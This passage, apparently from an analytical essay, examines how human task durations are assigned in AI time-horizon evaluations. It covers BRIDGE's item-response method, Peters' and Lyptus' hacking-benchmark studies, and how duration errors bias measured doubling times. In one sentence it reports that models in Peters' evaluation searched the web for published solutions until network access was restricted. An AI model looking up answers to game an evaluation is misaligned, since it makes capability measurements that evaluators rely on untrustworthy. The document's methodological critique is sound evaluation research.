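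A language model that estimated durations to within a factor of three on some other benchmark wouldn't necessarily do better than experts on METR's tasks. Durations are easier to guess when all the tasks have similar lengths, and a model given dozens of timed examples has an advantage over an expert given none. Timed examples are also hardest to get for tasks that take people a day or more, which is where evaluators most need estimates.

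If even 20 of a benchmark's tasks have human times, the evaluator can measure the language model's bias on those and correct its estimates for the rest. Without any human times, the evaluator has to assume that the bias and scatter measured on other benchmarks still apply. An error model fitted to those other benchmarks can't test this assumption, however many pairs of times it includes. Peters also used model-assisted estimates for the hacking tasks discussed in the next section.

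### Inferring durations from which models succeed

The second method infers a task's duration from which models solve it, without anyone having to read the task. If weak models solve a task, it is probably short, and if only the strongest do, it is probably long. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to assign durations to tasks in benchmarks that nobody has timed.

BRIDGE uses item response theory, the statistics of exam scoring mentioned earlier. Its two-parameter version gives the probability that a model succeeds on a task as

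P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. Liu and colleagues report a discrimination of 3.92 for METR's tasks and 1.10 for GDPval, a benchmark of professional office work. At these values, a model whose ability is one unit above a task's difficulty succeeds 98% of the time on METR's tasks but only 75% on GDPval.

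The fitting procedure estimates all three quantities together, by finding the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best explain the full table of successes and failures. A task's simple success rate depends on which models attempted it. A rate of 50% among nine models from 2024 and 2025 indicates a much harder task than 50% among a group that includes GPT-2. Item response theory accounts for this difference, so not every model has to attempt every task. Liu and colleagues had results for 51% of the possible pairs of model and task. When they randomly removed half of these results and repeated the fit, the new difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the old ones.

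Difficulty on this scale has no unit. To convert it to time, Liu and colleagues used 170 tasks from METR's original suite, which have human durations, and fitted a straight line:

log(human time) = slope × b + intercept

The line had an R² of 0.81, and each additional unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by 2.26. If a task of difficulty 0 takes ten minutes, one of difficulty 2 takes 10 × 2.26², or about 51 minutes. The line can convert any task's difficulty estimate into a duration.

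An R² of 0.81 is less impressive than it may seem. Kwa and colleagues had already found that human time explains about four fifths of the variation in average success on these tasks, and BRIDGE's difficulties for them come from METR's own published runs, so the fit largely repeats METR's result. The tasks also range from one second to 30 hours, which raises R², just as it raised the correlation for expert estimates. If the natural logarithms of the durations have a standard deviation of 2.5, which is plausible for such a range, an R² of 0.81 implies errors with a standard deviation of about 1.1. About 80% of the inferred durations would then be within a factor of four of METR's, which is no better than METR's expert estimates.

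### Tests on other benchmarks

Liu and colleagues first compared the inferred durations with the time bands for SWE-bench Verified. The median inferred duration rose from each band to the next, and BRIDGE matched the bands better than Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which estimated times from the task descriptions. Those two models' estimates were compressed, even though their prompt included reference points with the same boundaries as the bands.

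Agreement with the annotators' time bands tests BRIDGE's ordering of problems better than its absolute times. The annotators estimated times for an engineer who already knew the code, while BRIDGE is calibrated to METR's times for people new to the code, so good predictions should be longer than the annotations. The annotators put 61% of the problems above 15 minutes, but BRIDGE's distribution is centered at roughly 4 to 15 minutes, so its times are, if anything, too short.

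MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, provides even less of a test. Liu and colleagues treated each competition as three tasks: submitting a valid entry, beating the median score and winning a medal. They estimated 4 to 64 hours for most medals and much less for valid entries. But any run that wins a medal has also submitted a valid entry and beaten the median, so a medal can never have a higher success rate than the other two. The estimates would therefore have followed this order even if model difficulty were unrelated to human time.

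Cybench records the actual first solve time for each challenge. BRIDGE's estimates had an R² of 0.45 with these times, and 92.3% were between half and twice the recorded value. Durations based on plain success rates were much too short, and the estimates from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 were consistently too long.

These results cover only challenges that at least one model solved. When every model fails a task, the data show that it is beyond the strongest model's ability but not how far beyond, just as a censored attempt gives only a lower limit on a person's time. Liu and colleagues had a good statistical reason to exclude such challenges, but the exclusion means that BRIDGE can't assign reliable durations to the hardest tasks, which evaluators have the most trouble timing.

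The test must have covered 13, 26 or 39 challenges, since no other number up to 40 can give a share of 92.3%. That share is hard to reconcile with an R² of 0.45. First solve times in the full benchmark differ by a factor of up to 747, and if nearly all predictions were within a factor of two over such a range, the R² would be much higher. If the R² refers to logarithms and the errors are roughly normal, the two figures imply that the times of the included challenges have a standard deviation of only about 0.53 in the natural logarithm. With so little variation, predicting the same typical duration for every challenge would still get about 80% within a factor of two. One very large miss could also have lowered the R².

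Each challenge's difficulty is estimated from at most nine successes or failures, because nine of the models in the analysis ran on Cybench. Liu and colleagues note that some models may have refused requests for security reasons. If a refusal counts as a failure, it makes the challenge look harder and therefore longer, though it has nothing to do with how long a person would need.

### Why the language models "overestimated" Cybench

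Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 may have been right to give longer times. They were prompted to estimate how long an experienced competitor would need, working alone and without AI. Liu and colleagues compared these estimates with the fastest team's time, which may be much shorter than an individual's.

If a challenge's first blood took 11 minutes, the median solver would take about an hour, based on the earlier calculation in which 100 solvers start together and the median takes 5.6 times as long as the fastest. A model that estimated one hour would be right about the typical solver, but the test would score its estimate as more than five times too long.

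The prompt could also have raised the estimates. Its reference points included 20 to 45 minutes for an easy challenge and two to five hours for a hard one. The lowest was "5-20 minutes" for a trivial challenge, while Cybench's shortest first solve time is two minutes. If the reference points describe ordinary competitors, estimates based on them will be longer than a winning team's time. The prompt also included a reminder that these challenges often contain time-consuming dead ends. The test can't separate these effects from a real tendency to overestimate, which would require timing individuals on the same challenges.

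If this explanation is right, BRIDGE's estimates should also be longer than the first-blood times, because its scale comes from METR's durations, which describe typical successful professionals. But the estimates match the first-blood times. Perhaps the winning teams started late on many challenges, and the delays happened to make the logged times about as long as a typical professional's working time. Or the challenges may be easier for models than METR tasks of the same human length, which would make BRIDGE's estimates shorter than a typical professional's time by about the same factor as the first-blood times are.

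The second possibility requires only a moderate difference in ability. BRIDGE gives each model a single ability for all types of task. If the nine models are two units better at hacking challenges than at METR's tasks, BRIDGE will rate every challenge two units too easy and infer durations that are too short by a factor of 2.26², or 5.1. This is close to the factor of 5.6 between the median and the fastest of 100 solvers. The inferred durations could therefore match first bloods well because two errors cancel.

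The link between METR's tasks and Cybench is too weak to rule this out. Putting the two benchmarks on one scale directly requires models with results on both, and GPT-4o is the only one in the analysis. SWE-bench Verified also links them indirectly, since it shares six models with METR's tasks and seven with Cybench. GDPval and MLE-bench share no models with METR's tasks, so their estimated durations depend entirely on indirect links.

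### How independent the doubling time is

Liu and colleagues also used BRIDGE to calculate time horizons. They took the strongest model from each two-month period and converted its ability to a human time with the same line they used for tasks. The resulting 50% horizon doubles about every six months, which they present as independent validation of METR's trend.

Part of their reasoning assumes METR's exponential trend, so the relation it derives can't provide separate evidence for that trend. To explain why difficulty should be linear in the logarithm of human time, they assume that ability on the item response scale rises at a steady rate over calendar time and that METR's horizon grows exponentially. If both hold, ability must rise in proportion to the logarithm of the horizon. Difficulty is on the same scale as ability, so it must also be linear in log time.

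BRIDGE doesn't need this derivation, since the line was fitted to data. At a factor of 2.26 per unit, a horizon doubles whenever ability rises by log 2 / log 2.26, or 0.85 units, so a doubling time of six months corresponds to a gain of 0.85 units in six months. Only this gain comes from the models' results, because the line that converts it to human time depends on METR's durations.

Suppose that METR's durations understate the differences between tasks, so that a task recorded as 100 times longer than another really takes about 500 times as long. With correct durations, each unit of difficulty would multiply human time by about 3 instead of 2.26, and BRIDGE's doubling time would fall from six months to about four and a half. METR's doubling time would fall in the same proportion, from about seven months to about five. The two methods would agree as well as before, even though both published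 figures were wrong. Random errors in METR's durations would mostly average out when fitting the line, but a consistent error like this one would affect both methods equally.

The model results also overlap, since fourteen of the models in BRIDGE have results on METR's tasks, the newest being Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. The oldest models, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, have no other results, so the early part of BRIDGE's trend is METR's data fitted in a different way. In the later part, the abilities of newer models come from their results on SWE-bench Verified and the other benchmarks. This part shows that models kept improving at a broadly similar rate on tasks that METR didn't design, which is useful evidence that the trend isn't peculiar to METR's suite, but it isn't evidence that METR's durations are right.

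The agreement is also only approximate. Six months is close to METR's original doubling time of seven months, but METR's larger suite gives 131 days, a little over four months, for the period since 2023. BRIDGE's horizon for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5, is about two hours. METR (2026), in a January note on the method's limits, gave the same model 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which just includes BRIDGE's figure. BRIDGE's estimate depends on SWE-bench Verified alone, because Liu and colleagues had results for Claude Opus 4.5 on no other benchmark. The annotators expected only 45 of its 500 problems to take more than an hour.

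The straight line is doubtful for tasks of this length, because Nguyen and Fithian found that the relationship between difficulty and human time is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In this range, a task's difficulty tells an evaluator almost nothing about how long it takes people, but an evaluator using the straight line would still get a precise duration for each task. Most problems in SWE-bench Verified are short enough to be affected.

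### Difficulty for models and difficulty for people

A task can be hard for models for reasons that have little to do with how long it takes a person. No model completed the five-minute commenting job in METR's repository, so a method that infers durations from models' results would assign it a long time.

Li and colleagues treated 21 models as exam candidates. They used a one-parameter version of item response theory to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' answers, then compared the estimates with the questions' difficulty for real students.

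| Exam | Rank correlation between model and student difficulty | Share of the hardest third for students that over 90% of models solved |
|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 26% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32% |

On all four exams, the difficulty inferred from models' answers poorly predicted the difficulty for students. Medical questions that students found hard were often trivial for models, probably because many of these questions test recall of facts.

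These correlations don't refute BRIDGE, which works with a much wider range of tasks. Exam questions vary far less in how long they take than METR's tasks do, and models solved so many of the medical questions that their results contained little information about difficulty. But evaluators usually need to distinguish tasks within one benchmark, and model results can predict human times well across tasks that take from seconds to days while predicting them poorly among tasks of similar length.

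Model results also reflect flaws in the benchmark. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) estimates difficulties for 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks and warns that such estimates can include the effects of infeasible tasks, strict grading and familiarity. If an automatic grader rejects most correct answers, few models pass and the task's estimated duration is many hours, even if a person could finish it in ten minutes. If models have seen the solution in training, the estimated duration is only a few minutes. Excluding tasks that no model solved removes only the most extreme cases.

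Durations inferred from model results can't be used to test whether models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Kwa and colleagues found this pattern using human durations, and they could have found otherwise. When the durations come from the models' successes, long tasks are by definition the ones that models fail, so success has to fall with duration. A model's horizon is then its ability score converted into hours. It can still be used to rank models and show progress, but it contains no new information about how much human work they can do.

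Durations estimated from model results can also change when new models are added. If a new generation of models becomes unusually good at one kind of task, repeating the fit with their results will shorten the estimated human times for those tasks, even though people still take just as long. This would partly hide the new models' progress. Evaluators can avoid this by fixing the durations before testing new models, but the durations would still measure how difficult the tasks were for an earlier group of models.

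Inferred durations are more useful for finding errors than for replacing human times. If an expert estimates 20 minutes and the models' results imply ten hours, the expert may have missed something, the grader may be broken, or the task may be hard only for models. Someone can then inspect the task or time a person on it. Krsteski and Meyer similarly use differences between expected and observed difficulty to find tasks that may be infeasible or that models may have memorized.

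They also tried to predict how difficult tasks are for models without running any models on them, using features such as the length of the description and a small model's uncertainty while reading another model's reasoning about the task. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the difficulties inferred from results, and only 0.23 on benchmarks that the predictor hadn't seen. Another common measure, the probability that a successful attempt gets a higher predicted score than a failed one, was high even for bad predictors. Giving every task the same difficulty still scored 0.715, because strong models succeed more often whatever the task. Using such predictions to assign human times would add their error to the error from converting difficulty to hours.

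## How two studies timed the same hacking benchmarks

In July 2025, Sean Peters, a software engineer, applied METR's method to hacking tasks and found that the best models had a 50% time horizon of about six minutes. METR had estimated around an hour for the best models on software tasks. Only one of Peters's five datasets, Cybench, had recorded human times, which were how long the first team to solve each task took. He used these as reference points to estimate durations for two other benchmarks. In 2026 he and his colleagues published a larger study of the same benchmarks, with help from ten security professionals, and found a best horizon of about three hours.

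### How Peters assigned durations

Peters needed tasks ranging from seconds to hours so he could fit curves for both GPT-2 and the newest models. He combined two sets of short terminal commands with three sets of capture-the-flag challenges.

| Dataset | Tasks | Source of the durations |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 200 | Peters timed himself on some tasks and estimated the rest |
| NL2Bash | 162 | Model-assisted estimates, starting from Peters's own |
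| InterCode-CTF | 100 | Model-assisted estimates, with easier Cybench challenges as anchors |
| NYU CTF | 50 | Model-assisted estimates, with Cybench challenges as anchors |
| Cybench | 40 | First-blood times |

Peters wrote CyBashBench. Its tasks include picking the right command from four options and filling in a missing argument. He chose commands that a security professional would use often and could type almost without thinking. In NL2Bash, an existing dataset, each task is to write a command that does what an English sentence describes.

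For NL2Bash, Peters estimated some tasks by hand, had Claude Opus 4 estimate another batch, reviewed its answers and repeated the process until he had covered the dataset. He used the same procedure for InterCode-CTF, which has beginners' puzzles from picoCTF, and for NYU CTF, which has challenges from a university competition. For these two, he used Cybench challenges and their first-blood times as reference points. He reviewed the first-blood times with a model's help and kept nearly all of them.

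One of these anchors is a challenge in which the attacker must fool a filter that tracks which keys a server has stored. Its first-blood time is about 7.5 hours. If Peters or the model judged an NYU challenge to be half as long, that challenge would be assigned 3.75 hours, regardless of how much of the 7.5 hours the winning team had spent on other puzzles.

Peters had wanted better data and planned to collect solve times from old competition websites, but most of the sites were gone or inaccessible, and the benchmarks' authors didn't reply.

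### How the anchors' errors spread

If the Cybench times are too short for a typical professional, estimates based on them will be too short as well. Peters's review of the estimates couldn't reliably correct this, because he judged them against the same anchors. He also had no professional background in security, and he relied more on the model as tasks became longer and more complex.

The 40 first-blood times therefore influenced the durations of 190 tasks, about a third of the total. These include every task longer than four minutes, since no terminal task was longer than that. The error doesn't affect the terminal tasks, because their durations came from Peters's own times and estimates.

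An error that affects only the longer tasks distorts the time scale instead of multiplying every duration by the same factor. Suppose a model completes 90% of terminal tasks that take 15 seconds and 30% of competition tasks recorded at 30 minutes. A logistic curve through these two points gives a horizon of about 8 minutes. If the competition tasks really take 5.6 times as long, the factor for the fastest of 100 solvers, the horizon becomes about 27 minutes. That is only 3.5 times as long, because the times for the terminal tasks don't change.

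The error also affects the trend. Peters fitted his line to seven models released between November 2019 and June 2025, and the earliest models' horizons depend mostly on the terminal tasks. If the newest models' horizons should be 3.5 times as long and GPT-2's should stay the same, his doubling time would fall from about five months to about four and a half.

Another problem with InterCode-CTF is that its durations start at ten seconds, which is hardly enough time to read a challenge and submit a flag. The shortest Cybench anchor is two minutes, so Peters and the model had to extrapolate well below their reference points.

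### Explaining the gap with METR

The gap is wider for o3, which both Peters and METR tested. Kwa and colleagues give it a horizon of around 110 minutes on software tasks. In Peters's results, o3 did slightly worse than o4-mini, which was among the best models with a horizon of about six minutes. This makes o3's horizon at least 18 times shorter on his tasks than on METR's.

Peters suggested that elite hacking teams are probably much faster than the professionals METR hired. A commenter objected that a first blood is the fastest time in a group and doesn't show how long an expert typically needs. Peters agreed, and thought first-blood times could be a significant reason his horizons were low, because he had mainly relied on them to estimate times for the other competition tasks.

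In the example above, correcting the first bloods raised the horizon 3.5-fold, which is about half of a tenfold gap on the logarithmic scale. The true factor could be larger if the competitors varied more in speed, or smaller if the winning teams started late. Peters's study also differed from METR's in several other ways:

- Hacking may be harder for models. It often involves a long search with little feedback, and one wrong step can make an attack fail. In ordinary programming, there are more chances to find and fix mistakes.
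- Peters limited the number of tool calls, the actions a model can take in its environment, to 15 on InterCode-CTF and 25 on NYU CTF and Cybench. Some of these challenges took the winning teams many hours, and a model could easily run out of actions before finishing one.
- Some tasks in the existing benchmarks were impossible to solve. Peters spent much of his time on faults like these, but any that he missed would count as failures for every model.
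- Each model attempted each task only once, and few tasks took longer than ten minutes.

Single attempts make a horizon less precise but don't systematically lower it. A model that succeeds half the time on a task is as likely to be lucky as unlucky on its only run. Peters thinks this kind of noise is the most likely reason that o4-mini came out ahead of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But o4-mini also graded the answers to the terminal tasks, including its own. Peters found no obvious grading errors in the logs.

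Peters considered it nearly certain that models had seen many of the tasks in training, which should lengthen their time horizons. He also caught models searching the web for published solutions and restricted their network access.

The BRIDGE results described earlier are a reason to doubt that first bloods explain most of the gap, because the durations inferred on METR's scale were close to Cybench's first-blood times. If that match is right, a model's horizon measured in first-blood times should be about as long as its METR horizon, not a tenth of it. The tool-call limits or the estimates for the other two benchmarks would then have to explain more of the difference. But the match may come from two errors that cancel, so this evidence isn't strong.

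Better records can avoid some of the problems with first bloods. According to *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), Hack The Box estimates difficulty from the time between a participant's first access to a challenge, such as downloading its files, and their submission of the flag. It uses the median participant's time rather than the fastest, and because timing starts at first access, a team that opens a challenge late doesn't add hours to the estimate. Breaks and work on other challenges can still lengthen it. Evaluators also have to choose which participants count as experts, because entrants to an open competition range from casual players to professionals. The paper plots the resulting horizon against the share of top teams used, and the horizon changes with that share even though the models' results stay the same.

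### The Lyptus study

Peters paid for the 2025 study himself, which limited how many models he could test and how often he could run them. Late that year, he and Jack Payne began extending it. They planned to run each model three to five times per task and add two benchmarks based on real software vulnerabilities. They also planned to pay a security expert for time estimates and reconcile the estimates with first-blood times where they had them.

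This work led to the founding of Lyptus Research, a nonprofit AI safety group in Australia. On the Manifund funding page *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, Peters reports that ten security practitioners took part in the finished study and that paying them cost about $10,000.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes the main results. GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 3.2 hours. The horizon doubled every 9.8 months for frontier models released since 2019, or every 5.7 months counting only those released since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 were above both trend lines.

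The professionals' exact role is less clear. Clark describes a dataset of 291 tasks with "completion transcripts" and time estimates that the ten professionals had calibrated. He doesn't say whether the transcripts record attempts by people or by models, or how Lyptus combined recorded times with estimates. NorthSec's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Cybersecurity Tasks* (2026) describes a conference talk by a collaborator of Peters and Payne. It mentions a human baseline study, so people probably attempted at least some of the tasks.

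The $10,000 budget suggests that the professionals can't have attempted all 291 tasks. At an assumed $100 an hour, it pays for 100 hours of work. CyberGym, one of the new benchmarks, has tasks that take nearly three hours or longer, and 100 hours would cover at most about 35 of these, with no time left for other tasks. Many of the 291 durations must therefore be estimates, unless the professionals worked for far less than $100 an hour or most of the tasks were very short.

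It is also unclear how much the first-blood times still affect Lyptus's durations. If Lyptus followed the original plan, reconciliation may have moved an expert's estimate for a Cybench challenge toward the challenge's first-blood time. If the experts saw that time before estimating, it could also have anchored their estimates. Readers can look for the source of each duration in Lyptus's published data.

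### Old and new durations

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the Lyptus study, gives a range of task times for each benchmark. The table compares these second-hand figures with Peters's ranges from 2025.

| Benchmark | Peters, 2025 | Lyptus, 2026 | Change at the short end | Change at the long end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 1 s to 30 s | 5 s to 5.6 min | × 5 | × 11 |
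| NL2Bash | 4 s to 4 min | 9.5 s to 18.3 min | × 2.4 | × 4.6 |
| InterCode-CTF | 10 s to 10 min | 4.5 to 41.3 min | × 27 | × 4.1 |
| NYU CTF | 2 min to 6 h | 35.4 min to 6.8 h | × 18 | × 1.1 |
| Cybench | 2 min to 25 h | 37.4 min to 6.3 h | × 19 | × 0.25 |

The shortest durations in the three competition benchmarks rose by factors of 18 to 27, compared with 2.4 and 5 for the terminal tasks. We would expect this if Cybench's shortest times had been far too low and had made the InterCode-CTF and NYU CTF estimates too low as well.

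Cybench's longest time fell to a quarter of its old value, perhaps because the 25-hour first-blood time included sleep and work on other challenges. A single correction factor wouldn't have fixed both the short and long times.

However, the ranges aren't a task-by-task comparison. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* puts the Lyptus study's total at 291 tasks. Peters's earlier study had 552, so Lyptus must have dropped at least 261 of them, and more if some of the 291 come from the new benchmarks. If Lyptus dropped Cybench's longest challenge, the benchmark's maximum time could have fallen even if the times for its other challenges stayed the same.

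Selection is a less likely explanation for the rise at the short end. Zhang and colleagues report a 73% solve rate for Cybench challenges with first-blood times of 11 minutes or less. That percentage is only possible with at least 11 such challenges, out of Cybench's 40. Selection alone could explain the new minimum of 37.4 minutes only if Lyptus dropped all of them. If Lyptus kept even one, its duration must have at least tripled.

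The new durations may also have errors. In all three competition benchmarks, the longest task now takes about 9 to 12 times as long as the shortest, compared with 60 to 750 times before. Some of this narrowing may correct the exaggerated spread of first-blood times, but the new estimates may also be too close to the average, as Claude's estimates for software tickets were.

### Comparing models and trends

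GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro appear in both studies. Comparing o3's two horizons would be the most informative, because o3 could solve some of the competition challenges, but neither Clark nor The Decoder gives o3's horizon in the Lyptus study.

The Decoder gives a horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-2. Extending Peters's 2025 trend back from six minutes in mid-2025, at one doubling every five months, gives about 0.03 seconds at GPT-2's release. That figure is a point on the trend line, not GPT-2's measured horizon, and it is far below the shortest task in the study. Still, the two figures differ by a factor of nearly a thousand, and the competition durations can't explain much of the difference. Peters had given GPT-2 a score of zero on every competition challenge, so its horizon depended mainly on the terminal tasks, whose durations and selection may also have changed.

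This helps explain why the long-run trend became slower. Peters's trend starts in 2019, so his five months should be compared with Lyptus's 9.8 months, almost twice as long, rather than with Lyptus's 5.7. Correcting only the competition times would have made his trend steeper, so the weakest models' horizons must have risen even more than those of the strongest.

The best horizon rose from 6 minutes to 3.2 hours, a factor of 32. The two 2026 models came out about eight months after the newest model in Peters's study. At his doubling time of five months, the horizon would have tripled in that time, which leaves a roughly tenfold increase unexplained. The new durations could account for much of it, but so could the change in tasks, the looser limits on the models, or progress faster than his trend.

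The new benchmarks have tasks long enough to affect a three-hour horizon. CVEBench tasks, which require the model to exploit known vulnerabilities, have durations of 2.4 to 4.6 hours. CyberGym tasks, which require it to write an input that triggers a memory error, have durations of 2.8 to 6.5 hours. If models succeed more often on these tasks than on competition puzzles of the same length, adding them would raise the horizon even if every old duration had stayed the same.

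Lyptus also gave models a budget of two million tokens per task, close to AISI's limit of 2.5 million. A token budget can't be converted directly into a number of tool calls, but Lyptus's probably let models work for much longer than Peters's limit of 25 calls. When Lyptus raised the budget to ten million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon increased from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

The larger budget may not account for all of that increase. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus reran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. If Lyptus kept the earlier successes, the model got a second chance at each task it had failed. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds with probability p on one try succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)² when it can retry a failure, which reaches 50% when p is 29%. With slopes like those METR found, the retry would make the horizon 2.4 to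 3 times as long, or about 7.5 to 9.3 hours, even without a larger budget.

Models often succeed or fail consistently on a given task, so their attempts at it aren't fully independent, and the second chance probably mattered less than this. But the 10.5-hour figure comes from extending the fitted curve well beyond the longest duration listed for the Lyptus study, 6.8 hours, and a few extra successes on the longest tasks could move it by hours.

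These published totals aren't enough to separate the effect of the new durations from the other effects, but the underlying data might be. Peters published his evaluation logs from 2025, so someone could take the tasks both studies used, keep each recorded success and failure, and replace only the durations. Any change in o3's horizon would then come from the durations. Measuring the effect of the limits would require new runs, with o3 attempting the same tasks once with a limit of 25 tool calls and once with a limit of two million tokens.

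## How errors in durations change the measured horizon

An evaluator who changes only the task durations, keeping the recorded successes and failures, can calculate much of the change in the horizon with algebra. How the error varies from task to task matters more than its size. The doubling time is still correct if every duration is recorded as twice its true value, but steady progress appears to accelerate if only the long durations are doubled.

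### A constant factor

Let t be a task's true duration for the chosen reference person and t′ the duration in the dataset, and suppose that t′ = c × t for every task. The fitted success curve depends on durations only through the difference log H − log t. Adding log c to every log t leaves this difference unchanged if log H also rises by log c, so the measured horizon is

H′ = c × H

The 80% horizon changes by the same factor. On a plot of log horizon against release date, every point moves by the same distance, so the slope and the doubling time don't change. Suppose two models released 14 months apart have true horizons of one hour and four hours. If every duration is twice as long as it should be, their measured horizons are two hours and eight hours, which is still one doubling every seven months.

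Many choices of convention act roughly like a constant factor. Thomas Kwa, in his January note for METR, says that different conventions for human times could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25, and that consistency matters most. If horizons double every seven months, a factor of 1.25 equals a little over two months of progress.

An error that changes every horizon by the same factor affects forecasts much less than an error in the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues give the example of o1, whose 39-minute horizon would have to double about eight times to reach one working month. At 218 days per doubling, that takes 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the forecast date would be one doubling, or 0.6 years, later. Even a tenfold error would move the date by only about two years. But if the true doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later.

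### An error that grows with length

Suppose a task's recorded duration t′ depends on its true duration t as t′ = c × t^g. When g is above 1, the ratios between recorded durations are larger than the true ratios. With g = 1.2 and c chosen so that a one-minute task is recorded correctly, a one-hour task is recorded as 2 hours 16 minutes and an eight-hour task as more than 27 hours.

Taking logarithms gives log t′ = log c + g × log t, and substituting this into the exponent of the success curve gives

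b(log H − log t) = (b/g)(log H′ − log t′), where H′ = c × H^g

The curve keeps its shape, but its slope changes from b to b/g. Each true doubling of the horizon multiplies the measured horizon by 2^g, so a true doubling time of D is measured as D/g. If g = 1.2, a true doubling time of 7 months is measured as 5.8 months, and the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon rises from 5 to about 7.

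An exponent of 1.2 is a severe error in a suite with as wide a range of task lengths as METR's. The longest of its original tasks is about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so the error at the long end would be more than six times the error at the short end. If the long end were wrong by only a factor of two relative to the short end, g would be 1.075, and a doubling time of 7 months would be measured as 6.5. Kwa argues that because the range is so wide, errors related to task length wouldn't affect METR's doubling time much. The argument is weaker for a narrow suite. If tasks run from one hour to 16 hours, the same factor of two makes g 1.25, and a doubling time of 7 months would be measured as 5.6.

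SWE-bench Verified contains an error of this kind. In the small comparison described earlier, Kwa and colleagues found that baseliners needed about eight times the assigned duration for the shortest tasks, but close to the assigned duration for tasks of one to four hours. A fourfold difference in measured time became a 31-fold difference in assigned time, which corresponds to a g of about 2.5. Multiplying the benchmark's doubling time of about 70 days by 2.5 gives roughly 170 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks. The duration error is large enough to explain the faster trend on SWE-bench Verified, though timings of six tasks can't determine g precisely.

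The same formula fails to predict the horizons themselves. It predicts a horizon of about 6 minutes for o1 on SWE-bench Verified, based on o1's 39-minute horizon on METR's tasks, but the measured horizon was 51 minutes. Perhaps models are better at fixing bugs in well-known open-source projects than at METR tasks of the same length.

Real errors rarely follow an exact power law. Time spent reading instructions, for example, adds a roughly fixed amount to each task. If this overhead is five minutes, a rise in the horizon from 5 to 80 minutes is measured as a rise from 10 to 85. That is 3.1 doublings instead of four, so a true doubling time of seven months is measured as nine. Once the horizon exceeds a few hours, the overhead makes almost no difference and the measured doubling time returns to seven months, so steady progress seems to speed up.

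### Different sources at different lengths

Evaluators often use one source for short tasks and another for long ones. Suppose they time people on tasks of up to four hours and ask experts to estimate the rest, and the estimates are twice the true durations. A model with a true horizon of two hours will have a measured horizon that is approximately correct. A year later, the best model has a true horizon of eight hours but a measured horizon of 16. The true horizon has quadrupled, doubling every six months, but the measured horizon has grown eightfold, doubling every four months.

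The change of source adds one false doubling. More generally, if long durations are overestimated by a factor of k relative to short ones, they add log₂ k false doublings while models cross from one group of tasks to the other. If progress continues at the same rate, the next true doubling, from 8 to 16 hours, is measured as 16 to 32, so the measured doubling time returns to six months and the apparent acceleration ends. In practice the trend changes more gradually, because the logistic fit uses all the tasks, and those with overestimated durations start to affect a model's curve before its horizon reaches four hours. Peters's first hacking suite had a similar boundary at four minutes, where it switched from his own times for terminal commands to estimates anchored on first bloods.

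In his January note for METR, Kwa reports that his colleague Tom Cunningham has objected that most of METR's longer tasks have no timings, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

A modest error in the recorded lengths of long tasks could explain the recent acceleration in horizons. Kwa writes that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, doubling every three and a half months. If the long tasks were recorded at twice their length relative to the shorter ones, the true growth would be threefold, with a doubling time of 5.7 months. If they were too long by a factor of about 2.5, the doubling time would be about seven months, as in the old trend. METR's individual estimates are often wrong by that much, but individual errors partly cancel. To produce the whole acceleration, the long-task estimates would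 have to be too long by a factor of 2.5 on average, and nobody has measured their average error.

Even the direction of the error is uncertain. Kwa and colleagues expect the recorded durations of long tasks to be too short, because METR leaves out failed attempts. In that case, true progress in 2025 was faster than measured. But in its March note, METR argues that the recorded durations of most of the very longest tasks are too long, because a task is more likely to end up at the top of a noisy list if its recorded duration exceeds its true one. Both could be right about different tasks, since counting only successes shortens the durations of tasks that people have timed, and most of the longest tasks have only estimates. The UK AI Security Institute found a similarly fast trend in hacking, but this doesn't settle the question because that trend also depends mostly on estimates.

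### Random error

Even if durations are right on average, errors on individual tasks affect the fit. Suppose each recorded duration is the true one multiplied by a random factor that doesn't depend on the true duration. Statisticians call this classical error. A timing from a single person is roughly like this, because the person may happen to be fast or slow.

Classical error flattens the success curve. A model with a one-hour horizon will probably fail the tasks recorded at 30 minutes that really take two hours, and complete the tasks recorded at two hours that really take 30 minutes. Its success rate therefore falls more slowly with recorded duration than with true duration, which widens the gap between its 50% and 80% horizons.

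Classical error can also move the 50% horizon. Suppose that the natural logarithms of the true durations follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and that the errors have standard deviation e on the same scale. For a task with recorded duration t′, the average true log duration is

m + r(log t′ − m), where r = s² / (s² + e²)

Since r is below 1, tasks with extreme recorded durations are on average less extreme than they look. The model's success rate is 50% where this average equals log H. Solving for log t′ gives the measured horizon:

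log H′ = m + (log H − m) / r

Random errors multiply each horizon's distance from the middle of the suite by 1/r on a logarithmic scale, so strong models' horizons become too long and weak models' too short. The measured doubling time is r × D, which makes progress look faster than it is.

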